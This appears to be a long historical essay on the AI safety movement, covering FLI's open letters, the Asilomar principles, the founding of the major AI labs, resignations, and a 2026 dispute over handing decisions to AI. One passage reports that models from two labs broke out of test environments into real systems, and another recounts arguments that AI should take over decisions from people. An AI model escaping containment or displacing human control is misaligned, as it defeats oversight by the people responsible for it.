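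They signed an open letter. Russell, Tegmark and Daniel Dewey of Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute wrote the first draft, according to the institute. The letter recommended research on making AI "robust and beneficial" and stated that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". An attached list of research topics ranged from economics and law to computer security. The letter did not mention extinction or superintelligence, so researchers who thought the singularity was nonsense could sign it without contradicting their views.

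More than 8,000 people eventually signed the open letter, according to the Future of Life Institute. AAAI's magazine reprinted it as *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015) and noted that many of the association's Fellows had signed. The signatures are good evidence that work on safety had become respectable, but weak evidence that the signatories shared Yudkowsky's fears. The institute's timing was also good, since by Selman's account many researchers had already begun to change their minds.

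In July 2015 the institute published a second letter, opposing weapons that choose and kill targets without human control. By 2020, about 4,500 AI and robotics researchers had signed it (Belfield, 2020, *Activism by the AI Community*).

### How Musk's $10 million reached researchers

Shortly after the conference, Musk gave the institute $10 million for research. He said leading AI researchers were calling safety important and that he agreed with them. Kumar (2015), in *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial*, writes that this agreement prompted the donation. The agreement probably affected the timing of the donation more than Musk's opinion, since he had praised Bostrom's *Superintelligence* the year before. At the end of 2015 he helped found OpenAI.

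The institute offered $6 million of the gift in a first round and received nearly 300 applications. Open Philanthropy's *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015) reports that Musk had required the institute to pay out exactly $2 million in each of three years. Many applicants wanted money for only one or two years, so the institute could not have spent the whole budget on the best proposals. Open Philanthropy added $1,186,000, which solved that problem and paid for projects the institute would otherwise have rejected.

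In July 2015 the institute announced grants of about $7 million to 37 teams, roughly one in eight applicants. Engadget's *Elon Musk-backed project grants $7 million to AI researchers* (2015) puts the largest at $1.5 million. It went to Bostrom for a joint Oxford and Cambridge centre on AI policy, and the other 36 teams received about $150,000 each on average. Yudkowsky's institute received a grant, but so did Dietterich and Francesca Rossi, the president of the main international AI conference. Other teams studied how AI systems could explain their decisions or learn what people want by watching them, and how soldiers could keep control of AI weapons.

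Open Philanthropy was pleased with the choices and thought the panel had favoured neither mainstream academics nor the existing safety field. But Open Philanthropy was not a neutral judge. Dewey, who helped administer the competition, was a friend and former colleague of one of the Open Philanthropy staff involved. Five applicants had ties to the Oxford institute where Dewey worked. The head of Yudkowsky's institute shared a house with two analysts at GiveWell, Open Philanthropy's parent organisation. Open Philanthropy disclosed all these ties itself, and the field was so small that it would have been hard to find competent people who did not know each other.

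The competition's worst gap was that it funded relatively little work on deep learning, which turned out to be the method behind the systems that people now worry about. The institute told finalists that requests for less than $100,000 were more likely to succeed, and it limited what universities could charge for overheads. Some strong applicants from leading institutions withdrew, and Open Philanthropy thought this might be one reason for the gap. The grants may have mattered more for showing academics that they could work on safety and still get money and keep their reputations.

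### Twenty-three principles at Asilomar

In January 2017 the institute held a second conference at Asilomar, where the AAAI panel had met in 2009. This time it wanted the participants to agree on principles for AI. The Future of Life Institute's *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017) describes the procedure:

1. Staff read existing reports on AI and condensed the views they found into a draft list.
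2. They surveyed the participants before the meeting and revised the list heavily.
3. At the meeting, small groups discussed the wording, and sometimes produced rival versions of one principle.
4. All the participants then stated whether they supported each version, and the institute kept those with at least 90% support.

The final list has twenty-three principles. Five are about research and thirteen are about ethics, including privacy, safety and shared prosperity. The last five are about advanced AI. One of these is to plan against "catastrophic or existential risks", and another is to develop superintelligence only for the benefit of all humanity.

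Requiring 90% agreement removed the contentious proposals, and those that remained were often bland. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist popular in the rationalist community, attended and called most of the proposals "generic platitudes" in Slate Star Codex's *Notes From The Asilomar Conference On Beneficial AI* (2017). Some participants rolled their eyes, while others nearly came to blows. The philosopher Patrick Lin, who also attended, said in Stanford CIS's *These 23 Principles Could Help Us Avoid an AI Apocalypse* that it was hard to set standards for a field with "no cohesive identity".

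Alexander thought the conference had a different purpose, to make superintelligence a normal subject. The organisers offered several days on unemployment and biased algorithms, with an afternoon on superintelligence in the middle. Sceptics could tell their friends they had come for the other sessions. They then heard prestigious people call for "breaking the taboo" on safety research and the audience applaud. In Alexander's view, this gave everyone the impression that everyone else agreed, whether or not they did. He was an enthusiastic guest, which makes the admission more credible.

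The signatories included Demis Hassabis of DeepMind, the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio, Stephen Hawking, Musk and Ray Kurzweil. Some had reservations. The computer scientist Dan Weld agreed that nobody should assume an upper limit on what AI will be able to do, but disliked the suggestion that superhuman AI was close. He was much more worried about lost jobs and terrorists.

The European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies' *Statement on Artificial Intelligence, Robotics and 'Autonomous' Systems* (2018), written for the European Commission, called the Asilomar AI Principles one of the "leading initiatives" but observed that most signatories were scientists, AI researchers and people from industry. The group wanted a process that involved the rest of society. In August 2018 the California legislature endorsed the principles with no votes against, and the Future of Life Institute's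 *State of California Endorses Asilomar AI Principles* (2018) presented this as a success. The Federation of German Scientists' *Policy Paper on the Asilomar Principles on Artificial Intelligence* (2018) examined the principles critically.

The California vote shows how little such an endorsement can mean. The resolution was not binding. In 2023 the Assembly passed a nearly identical one by 74 votes to 0, but it never got out of committee in the Senate. According to the committee analysis reproduced in CalMatters' *ACR 96* (2023), the measure did not specifically address the threat of extinction. The analyst had apparently overlooked that the principles legislators approved name existential risks, the movement's main concern.

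Belfield is more positive. He worked at the Cambridge centre that had helped pay for the Puerto Rico meeting, and he analysed AI researchers as an epistemic community. Research on earlier groups of this kind, such as nuclear scientists, suggests that experts have most influence when an issue is new and technical, and when they have access to decision makers and are more united than their opponents. Belfield thought these conditions largely held for AI researchers when he wrote, and that their 2015 campaigns had helped set the terms on which governments later discussed AI ethics. More than a dozen other sets of principles followed the Asilomar list. He warned that the researchers' influence could shrink as the subject became more political.

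### The pause letter and the superintelligence statement

In March 2023, within two weeks of OpenAI releasing GPT-4, the institute published a letter asking AI companies to briefly pause training of more powerful systems. The letter quoted one of the Asilomar principles, on managing advanced AI with care, and said nobody was following it. Several of the people competing to build these systems had signed the principles six years earlier. The institute dropped the idea of a short pause in its next major appeal, in October 2025.

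| | Letter of March 2023 | Statement of October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Demand | Stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 | Prohibit the development of superintelligence |
| When it would end | After at least six months | Once scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it |
| Who should act | AI companies, or governments if the companies refuse | Not stated |
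| First signatories | More than 1,100, mainly from technology and research | More than 800, from technology, politics, religion, the armed forces and entertainment |
| Later total | More than 30,000 | More than 100,000 |

The letter called for the pause to be "public and verifiable" and to include all the key companies, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023). Fortune (2023) reported that, besides Musk, the early signatories included Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak and the heads of two smaller AI companies, Stability AI and Conjecture. Within days the institute counted more than 1,800 chief executives and 1,500 professors among the signatories.

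The institute's staff wrote the letter after consulting Bengio, Russell and the heads of several campaign groups. The other signatories saw it only when asked to sign. Someone shared it online before the planned date, and pranksters added false names, which the institute had to remove.

For *Why They're Worried*, Struckman and Kupiec (2023), two students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, interviewed early signatories about their reasons for signing. *Wired* reported that relatively few of them saw AI as a looming threat to humanity, and that many were more troubled by the speed of competition between companies. As in 2015, signatories had different reasons for signing, though this letter made a definite demand.

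No major company announced a pause. Sam Altman said in April 2023 that OpenAI was not yet training GPT-5, but he did not present this as a response to the letter. Musk had registered a new AI company, xAI, in March, the same month as the letter. In May the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement from a different charity, which said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority but did not ask them to stop anything. Britain held an international summit on AI safety in November. The letter probably helped put extinction on front pages that spring, but ChatGPT had already alarmed governments, and it is impossible to say whether the summit would have happened without the letter.

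The 2025 statement was about 30 words long, and the institute sought signatories far outside computer science. Geoffrey Hinton and Bengio, two of the most cited researchers in AI, signed alongside Prince Harry, the right-wing broadcaster Steve Bannon, President Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice, and a former chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff. This range of signatories makes it hard to dismiss the statement as the project of one party or profession. None of the heads of leading AI companies, who now included Musk, signed it.

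Superintelligence does not exist, so a regulator would have to decide which present-day training runs count as developing it. The statement also did not define "broad scientific consensus", and scientists may find it hard to agree that a system is safe before anyone has built something close to it. Supporters can reply that this difficulty is intended, because companies should bear the burden of proof. That is roughly the strong form of the precautionary principle, which Max More had opposed in 2004. Companies have continued to develop more capable systems since the statement appeared.

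### What critics said and how the institute replied

The 2023 letter cited a paper by Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Margaret Mitchell and Angelina McMillan-Major on the dangers of large language models. Within days, the four objected that the letter was about imaginary "powerful digital minds" and ignored how companies were already exploiting workers, taking people's data and concentrating power. They wanted laws forcing companies to disclose their training data and answer for the results. They also accused the institute of hype, saying that warnings about godlike machines make the companies' products sound more impressive than they are.

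The Future of Life Institute answered critics of its letter in *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023). It agreed that discrimination, misinformation and lost jobs were serious problems, pointed to laws it had supported to address them, and said that these concerns and its own were "not mutually exclusive". It responded to the charge of hype by saying that many leading scientists thought human-level AI was achievable and that companies openly said they were trying to build it.

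This is a fair answer to the charge that the institute did not care about present harms, but it does not fully answer the complaint about attention, because a minister or a newspaper can deal with only so many AI stories in a week. According to Tech Policy Press, Kamala Harris, then US vice president, made the same complaint around the time of the British summit. She asked whether a woman whose abusive partner threatens her with faked explicit photographs would not find that existential.

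People in the industry had different objections. Andrew Ng and Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, argued that a pause would hold back useful research and that governments should regulate products instead. Others feared that China would catch up. Altman said the letter lacked technical detail about where a pause was needed.

The institute replied that a pause could apply above a fixed amount of computing power, which is a reasonable measure of how capable a system will be. It also said that six months was too short for anyone else to catch up. But six months is also very short for solving the safety problem. The institute accepted that the necessary agreements would take longer, and said it hoped companies would use the time to start coordinating.

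The precedent it cited was the 1975 Asilomar conference, where biologists who had halted some experiments on recombinant DNA agreed on rules for resuming them. Those biologists worked mostly in universities and public laboratories, without investors waiting for a product or a rival company about to release one.

### Buterin's gift and the institute's lobbying

In 2015 the institute had no paid staff. In May 2021 Vitalik Buterin, the inventor of Ethereum, transformed its finances with a gift of Shiba Inu, a joke cryptocurrency. The coin's creators had sent him a huge number of coins without asking him, and he gave many of them to charity. *Politico* reported in 2024 that the institute's tax return valued its income from the gift at about $665 million. That is more than 60 times what Musk had given, and about 150 times what Buterin gave to Yudkowsky's institute in 2021.

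Wikipedia's *Future of Life Institute* lists a $25 million grant programme on existential risk, which the institute announced in July 2021. The institute now has more than 35 staff in the United States and Europe. Its reserve is so large that it doesn't need money from AI companies and can offend them without risking its funding. But members and small donors can't put pressure on it by withholding donations either, and the public has little say in how it uses the money.

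Much of the institute's work is ordinary lobbying. The European Commission's first draft of the AI Act, in 2021, regulated AI mainly by its use, for example in hiring or policing. The institute argued that the law should also cover general-purpose systems, which can do many different tasks, and the final Act does. Member states had started to write such systems into their drafts before ChatGPT appeared, so the institute's campaign came early enough to have influenced the law. But other groups asked for the same change, and ChatGPT made it much easier to defend.

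The Future of Life Institute has also found allies for narrower causes. In March 2026 Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, told state agencies to work with it on protecting families from harmful AI companion apps, with measures including training for crisis counsellors and a form for reporting harm. In September 2026 the institute, six governments and the Red Cross sponsored a forum in New York where ministers called for talks on a treaty on autonomous weapons. Governments had still not begun to negotiate the treaty 11 years after the institute's letter on those weapons.

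### Protesters and the argument over a mass movement

PauseAI, a protest group that began in the Netherlands in 2023, wants governments to halt the development of the most powerful AI systems. In June 2025 its members demonstrated outside Google DeepMind's London office, and that September two activists from outside the group went on hunger strike at the offices of DeepMind and Anthropic. In March 2026 one of the hunger strikers, Michaël Trazzi, organised a march in San Francisco called Stop the AI Race. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* estimates the crowd at between a few dozen and a couple of hundred, mostly white men. Nate Soares, president of Yudkowsky's institute, spoke at the march. Among other things, the marchers demanded that each company promise to pause if all the others did.

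On 10 April 2026 someone threw a petrol bomb at Altman's house. Police arrested a 20-year-old man who had written about existential risk and had reportedly posted 34 messages in PauseAI's public chat over about two years. PauseAI condemned the attack and all violence. A few dozen messages in an open forum do not show that the group encouraged him. Campaigners who tell people that a company may kill everyone have long needed to offer them peaceful ways to respond, and the attack made that need more pressing.

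People in AI safety disagree about whether to try to lead a popular movement. In *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), an interview study of 17 experts, common complaints were that the field was too insular and its arguments too theoretical. All 17 took existential risk at least somewhat seriously, so the critics were sympathetic to the field's concerns. Several criticised Yudkowsky's institute, but nobody from the institute was available to respond.

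Alex McCoy of the campaign group Humans First told Transformer that Congress will pass AI laws regardless, and that organised groups of voters will decide what is in them. He wants to start with jobs, surveillance and children, and to present extinction as one more result of leaving a few billionaires in control. The commentator Anton Leicht fears that such a coalition would win its data centre bans and child safety laws but drop existential risk. He thinks the field's best assets are its experts' credibility and the public's vague support for regulation, and that a badly run movement could damage both.

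The institute's history gives some support to both McCoy and Leicht. It won over researchers by talking about jobs and weapons as well as superintelligence, which is close to McCoy's plan. But the California legislature then approved the resulting principles, apparently without noticing the part about extinction, and Leicht expects the same thing to happen on a larger scale. McCoy's approach looks more likely to produce AI laws of some kind, but Leicht worries that they might not be the right ones. The field's technical experts also have little experience of organising people unlike themselves. Transformer points out that women are much more concerned about AI than men but are scarce in AI safety.

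### Did the campaigns change public opinion?

In Pew Research Center polls, 37% of Americans said in 2021 that they were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI, and 38% said so in December 2022. By August 2023 the share had risen to 52%. The pause letter was published within those eight months, but most of the public's first experience of ChatGPT also came in that period, since it had been available for only two weeks at the time of the December poll. The June 2025 poll is more useful for separating their effects. It found that 50% were more concerned, after two more years of campaigning.

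The institute's poll, published three days before the 2025 statement, found that three quarters of American adults wanted strong regulation of AI. The institute released the poll to support its campaign, but the result is evidence that it was appealing to an existing majority. Transformer reported that by the spring of 2026 an NBC News poll had found that voters' opinion of AI was worse, on balance, than their opinion of the US immigration enforcement agency.

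The campaigns do not seem to have caused this hostility. If they had, people should worry most about existential risk, the campaigners' main subject. In a 2025 survey by the research group Seismic, which Transformer also cites, it came last among the public's concerns about AI in every demographic group. People can still fear extinction when a pollster asks about it directly, and the campaigns may well have taught them to recognise the idea. But most of the anger seems to come from jobs, scams and data centres, and the institute has moved towards those subjects more than the public has taken up its concern with superintelligence.

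## The founding of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic

People who had warned about superintelligence helped found, fund or advise DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, three of the leading developers of advanced AI. Some critics conclude that the warnings helped start the race to build it. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, writes that the people most vocal about existential risk "have done as much to prop up and speed along industry development" as anyone. It cites an article about Geoffrey Hinton, but he had worked on neural networks for decades before he began to warn the public about them in 2023, so the origins of the three companies are a better test of the critics' claim.

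| | DeepMind | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Started | 2010, London | 2015, San Francisco | 2021, San Francisco |
| Founders | Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg, Mustafa Suleyman | Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever and others | Dario and Daniela Amodei and other former OpenAI staff |
| First money | £1.4 million from Peter Thiel and his fund | Pledges of $1 billion from Musk, Altman, Thiel and others | $124 million in a round led by Jaan Tallinn |
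| First large corporate backer | Google, which bought it in 2014 for a reported $650 million | Microsoft, $1 billion in 2019 | Google, a reported $300 million by early 2023 |

### DeepMind and the party at Thiel's house

Of DeepMind's founders, Legg had the closest links to the movement. He had worked with Ben Goertzel and Peter Voss, and has said that a book by Ray Kurzweil convinced him in about 2001 that human-level AI was likely by the late 2020s. The Singularity Institute's Canadian branch gave him a $10,000 prize for his doctoral research on machine superintelligence. In 2011 he told LessWrong that AI was his "number 1 risk for this century".

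Hassabis was a chess prodigy and a video game designer before earning a doctorate in neuroscience. He wanted to build intelligent machines that would speed up science.

Both men spoke at the 2010 Singularity Summit. According to the New York Times, Eliezer Yudkowsky introduced them to Thiel at a party at his San Francisco house, where Hassabis talked to Thiel about chess. Thiel and his venture capital fund then became DeepMind's first major investors. Tallinn also invested early, though the sum is rarely reported. Musk followed, and later said he had wanted to keep an eye on the technology rather than make money.

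DeepMind is the clearest case of the movement helping to start an AI company. The introduction to Thiel came before his investment, and in 2010 few investors would have considered a company that had no product and aimed to build AGI. But Hassabis and Legg already had that aim when they met Thiel, and they might have found other investors two or three years later, once neural networks had begun to attract large companies.

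### OpenAI as an answer to Google

In early 2015, Altman wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He thanked several people for reading drafts, including Dario Amodei, Holden Karnofsky and Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran Yudkowsky's institute.

That May, Altman emailed Musk to propose an AI project. He wrote that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, so it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". The email became public through Musk's later lawsuit against OpenAI. Musk had a similar motive. Google now owned DeepMind, and he had quarrelled with Google's co-founder Larry Page, whom he thought careless about the danger.

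OpenAI opened in December 2015 as a non-profit. Its launch statement, which the AI Now Institute quotes, said that human-level AI could bring huge benefits and that it was "equally hard to imagine how much it could damage society" if people built or used it wrongly. OpenAI received much less money than its founders had announced. It later put Musk's gifts at less than $45 million and those of all other donors at more than $90 million. The other donors included Open Philanthropy, whose $30 million grant also gave Karnofsky a seat on the board.

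The email is strong evidence that fear of AI contributed to OpenAI's founding, because Altman wrote it privately and before the founding. But wanting to beat Google is also an ordinary business motive. The two motives are hard to separate, because someone who thinks a dangerous technology is inevitable and trusts himself more than his rivals has a moral reason to do what an ambitious founder would want to do anyway.

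### Altman's remarks on Yudkowsky

In February 2023, Altman wrote on Twitter that Yudkowsky had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else". He said Yudkowsky had interested many people in AGI, had helped DeepMind to get funding and "was critical in the decision to start openai". He also wrote that Yudkowsky might at some point deserve the Nobel Peace Prize for this. The political scientist Farrell (2026) overstates this in *What AI debates have to do with alchemy*, writing that Altman thinks Yudkowsky deserves a Nobel Prize. Altman's praise was barbed, since by then Yudkowsky thought that building AGI would probably kill everyone.

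Altman's claim about DeepMind agrees with the New York Times account of the party. His claim about OpenAI deserves some weight because he helped make the decision. But his 2015 email is about Google and does not mention Yudkowsky, and the book he recommended on AI risk that year was by Nick Bostrom. Yudkowsky's influence on OpenAI was probably real but mostly indirect. The first part of the tweet is a large exaggeration, given what engineers at Google and elsewhere were doing at the time.

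### Anthropic's departure and its first investors

Dario Amodei led research at OpenAI while it built GPT-3, the large language model it released in 2020. At the end of that year he left with his sister Daniela and several colleagues. He has since said that the group believed larger models would keep becoming more capable, and wanted to make safety part of the work from the start. He thought pursuing their own vision would be more productive than continuing to argue with OpenAI's leaders about theirs.

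The Amodeis have long-standing links to effective altruism. Dario's involvement with GiveWell dates to 2008, according to Shultz's *With Anthropic's IPO, Effective Altruism Is Ascendant. Which Is Bad* (2026), a hostile article that draws on a New York Times investigation. Daniela married Karnofsky, GiveWell's co-founder, and their 2017 wedding website said that both were "excited about effective altruism". Dario told an interviewer in 2023 that he was not an effective altruist but was "very sympathetic to a lot of it". Daniela said in 2025 that she did not identify with the term.

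Shultz finds these denials absurd. They don't convincingly describe the couple's social world, but the early link had little to do with superintelligence. In the 2010 blog post that Shultz cites, Dario was deciding whether to give $10,000 to a charity that prevented tuberculosis in adults or to one that vaccinated African children.

Tallinn led Anthropic's first funding round in 2021, and Dustin Moskovitz, the Facebook co-founder whose fortune pays for most of Open Philanthropy's grants, took part. Sam Bankman-Fried led the second round, which raised $580 million in April 2022. His cryptocurrency businesses invested about $500 million of that, or 71% of the $704 million raised in the two rounds. After those businesses collapsed and a jury convicted him of fraud, administrators sold the shares in 2024 for about $1.3 billion to help repay customers.

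Anthropic might have found the money without its early backers, since its founders had just built the best language model in the world and Google invested within two years. The early backers probably influenced the terms of investment more than whether the company got funded, because they shared the founders' worries and had less reason to object to unusual limits on their own power. By the time Anthropic went public in November 2026, its largest private investors included Amazon, Google and Microsoft, according to Shultz.

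Anthropic added to the competition even before it released its chatbot, Claude. It had a working version in the summer of 2022 and has said it delayed the release partly to avoid starting a race. That November, according to *The Atlantic*, OpenAI's leaders heard that Anthropic was working on a chatbot and hurried to release their own, ChatGPT, first.

### What the movement did not supply

None of this would have mattered much if the technology had not worked, and the movement contributed little to making it work. In 2012 Hinton and two students, Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever, won a contest to identify objects in photographs. Their neural network failed to include the right label among its five best guesses for 15% of images, compared with 26% for the next best entry. They trained it in about a week on two graphics cards made for video games.

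That December, Google, Microsoft, the Chinese company Baidu and DeepMind bid for the three men's new firm, which had no products. DeepMind soon dropped out for lack of money, and Google won with a bid of $44 million. Google had started its own deep learning team the year before and wanted the technology for search, speech recognition and advertising.

Google also supplied the design behind modern chatbots. In 2017, eight of its researchers published the transformer, a type of neural network they had developed mainly to improve translation. OpenAI then trained transformers on much more text with much more computing power. The AI Now Institute says recent advances depended on scaling up data and computing, which gave the advantage to the few companies that already controlled both.

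An email released in the US government's antitrust case against Google shows why Microsoft paid for OpenAI's computing. In June 2019 Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, wrote to its chief executive that he had become "very, very worried" about how far ahead Google was in training large models. A month later Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI, roughly seven times what all of OpenAI's donors had given.

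The claim that the movement started the race is partly right. Without it, Google and its competitors would still have built ever larger neural networks, because these were useful and becoming cheaper to train. But DeepMind might have started later or not at all, OpenAI was a response to Google's purchase of DeepMind, and Anthropic was a response to OpenAI. Each company's founders thought the leading AI developers should include a careful one, and each company added another competitor. These companies also openly aimed for AGI when Google's managers were thinking mainly about products. Nobody can say by how many years this sped up AI development, but ChatGPT alone probably made Google move faster than it had planned.

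### Boards, trusts and pledges

The founders knew commercial pressure might override safety, and tried to guard against it. DeepMind's founders made an ethics board a condition of the sale to Google. *The New York Times* reports that the board met only once, in August 2015, at the headquarters of Musk's company SpaceX. Musk helped launch OpenAI four months later. DeepMind also spent years asking for a legal structure that would give it more independence, but *The Wall Street Journal* reported in 2021 that Google had refused.

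OpenAI gave the board of its non-profit control over the whole organisation. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with any other careful project that came close to building AGI first, and to help that project instead.

In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Two of the four directors who voted to dismiss him had ties to effective altruism. Helen Toner had worked at Open Philanthropy, and Tasha McCauley was on the board of an effective altruist charity. Microsoft offered jobs to Altman and anyone who followed him, and more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave. Altman returned within five days, and Toner and McCauley left the board.

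OpenAI's directors had the legal power to remove Altman but could not enforce it, because staff and investors could take the company's work elsewhere. They objected to his honesty rather than to a particular dangerous system, so the episode does not show what would happen if a board tried to stop such a system. Tallinn, who had invested in two of the three companies partly to make them safer, said afterwards that the world should not rely on such voluntary schemes.

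Anthropic has a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in the company and choose a majority of its directors. In 2023 Anthropic published a safety policy that committed it to pause if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. It dropped that pledge in February 2026, according to The Straits Times' *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (2026). Anthropic argued that if it paused alone, less cautious rivals would dominate the industry and everyone would be less safe.

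That argument may be correct, but it was just as good in 2023, when Anthropic already had less cautious rivals. The difference is probably that keeping the pledge had become more likely to require a sacrifice. The argument would also justify building almost anything as long as a competitor was more reckless. In the blog post *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026), a writer from the rationalist community, still credits the company with bold stands and a relatively strong safety culture, though he thinks that culture is inadequate.

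Companies have sometimes made smaller sacrifices, such as a brief halt in training, which is much easier to accept than an indefinite one. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each announced that their models had broken out of test environments and got into real computer systems. In August, OpenAI stopped training its latest models for two weeks and then resumed under tighter controls, The Straits Times reports.

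### Should people who fear AI work for these companies?

Many safety researchers join AI companies for the same reason Anthropic gave, that someone less careful would otherwise do the work. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) describes leaving the funder after more than six years to help design Claude's character. Evan Hubinger, who came from Yudkowsky's institute, leads Anthropic's alignment research.

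Jacob Coxon, 27, no longer accepted this reasoning when he resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026. He had spent three years working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from vast quantities of data, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. He announced his resignation in a series of posts on X, in which he accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". The posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to the Associated Press article *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026).

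Coxon thought the companies' safety work was too weak for the pressure they were under, though he did not say it was fake (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). He said researchers could see the danger but carried on because they expected a competitor to move faster if they stopped. He also thought private companies should not be making this decision alone.

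Coxon's warning is hard to dismiss as hype. Mills (2026) reports in *Scoop* that he left Anthropic two months before his shares would have vested, although he still had shares in OpenAI. But he had been at Anthropic for only four months, and he told Mills that he had not seen the company compromise safety to keep up with competitors. He was worried about what it would do later, because "if you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners". His account is good evidence of the mood inside the companies, but he did not reveal any particular misconduct.

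Anthropic and OpenAI did not immediately comment, but Coxon's former colleagues did. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, thought this resignation differed from earlier ones because key staff still at the company publicly agreed with Coxon. Hubinger wrote that Coxon was correct and put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10%. He believed Anthropic was "trying its best" but did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to have one. Nobody can check his personal estimate of the risk. His statement about the plan is more informative because finding one is his job.

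Amodei said he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him", then published a plan to keep building, according to the blog post *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026). At the end of July, he had already joined more than 1,000 people in the industry in asking Washington to support a coordinated slowdown. *Anthropic Researcher's Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that further calls for a slowdown from company heads added to the surge of attention after Coxon's post.

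Another researcher had left Anthropic's safety team two weeks before Coxon. Benton (2026), in *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, writes that many of his colleagues were terrified by the systems they were building. They felt they could either leave and let less conscientious people replace them, or stay and perhaps take part in enormous harm. Benton was joining METR, an outside organisation that evaluates AI companies' systems. He thinks that a slowdown is technically possible but that companies could currently face antitrust action if they agreed to one among themselves. He also doubts that politicians will act while nobody outside the companies can see how fast the technology is advancing.

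In October, Yoshua Bengio published an open letter asking safety-minded employees to leave AI companies (Bengio, 2026). He admitted that he had ignored warnings about his own work for years because he wanted to keep doing it. He conceded that insiders have far more information and resources than the public, but he thought that safety teams were not slowing the race enough and that their work sometimes conflicted with the companies' main goal of releasing the next model. He rejected the argument that a company must build advanced AI before China or a less moral American rival does, because he thought no country or company was prepared to build it safely.

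Bengio was also recruiting for LawZero, a Montreal non-profit he had founded the previous year to try to build AI that will not deceive people or resist their instructions. He wrote that Canada and Germany had just committed more than $200 million to its work, and that LawZero needed people like his readers.

The two sides largely agree about the danger but disagree about what one careful employee can change. Someone who improves a company's tests may prevent a serious accident, but may also help the company release a more powerful model sooner. Leaving does not always slow development either. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI because they wanted to work more safely, and they created one of its strongest competitors. People who join an evaluator such as METR avoid creating a competitor, but they depend on companies to give them access.

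### The November dispute over giving power to AI

On 25 November 2026, a week after Anthropic's shares began trading, the news site Axios started an argument about what people should do with a superintelligence that worked. *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026) reported that many people at Anthropic thought humanity should hand over some decisions to such systems. Unnamed sources told Mills that some employees expected this to happen and thought that in many cases it should. In their view, once AI can prevent disasters or cure diseases better than any person, keeping people in control becomes irrational or even unethical. They compared this to letting self-driving cars replace human drivers once statistics show the cars are safer.

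Mills also collected Amodei's remarks. In February Amodei had said that people would want AI to take over decisions when lives or safety were at stake, though society would need time to adapt. In 2024 he predicted that AI systems might one day lead research projects and give orders to human scientists. In an essay that year he described a possible economy in which AI systems distribute resources according to what they judge worth rewarding in people. But he also said that in many cases people would want to stay in charge even if they made worse decisions.

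Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's AI work, wrote that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI. Altman said he wanted people to have "agency over the future". Neither named Anthropic. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, told Axios that expecting a handover was extremely common in AI safety circles, though not everyone there welcomed one.

Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to "surrender human free will" to AI, as Castro (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*. He wanted AI to remain subject to legitimate democratic processes. Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* that he opposed letting AI govern but thought it could be desirable to let it drive a car, design a cancer drug or write software by itself. He accused his rivals of repeating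 slogans about human agency while doing nothing different in their products.

The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) noted that Anthropic's chief did not address his earlier remarks. Most of them are consistent with his denial. People can hand a safety-critical task to a machine without letting it govern, and he offered the AI-run economy only as one possibility. That economy is the hardest example to reconcile with the denial, since deciding who gets what is a large part of governing. The denial doesn't contradict the report about his staff, because he was speaking for himself.

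The idea long predates Anthropic. Yudkowsky proposed in 2004 that a superintelligence should act on humanity's idealised wishes, while James Hughes wanted AI to remain under democratic control. Amodei has now publicly taken a position on government that is closer to Hughes's.

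## Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, and AI safety as a profession

Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, is a San Francisco organisation that directs the giving of wealthy donors, mainly the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. When it began funding AI safety in 2015, very few people earned a living from the subject. Its money has since helped create training programmes, research groups and fellowships that let students start paid careers in the field.

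### Where the money comes from and where it goes

Open Philanthropy began as a project within GiveWell, and Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, Good Ventures, supplied nearly all of the money. By 2024 Good Ventures was giving almost fast enough to spend the couple's fortune within their lifetimes, according to Open Philanthropy's *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025*, so Open Philanthropy's staff began looking seriously for other donors.

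The new name was partly meant to help with that search. The old name had also caused confusion. A Coefficient Giving staff member said on the Effective Altruism Forum that some journalists thought Open Philanthropy was part of OpenAI. In 2025 the organisation gave away more than $1 billion, including over $200 million from donors other than Good Ventures.

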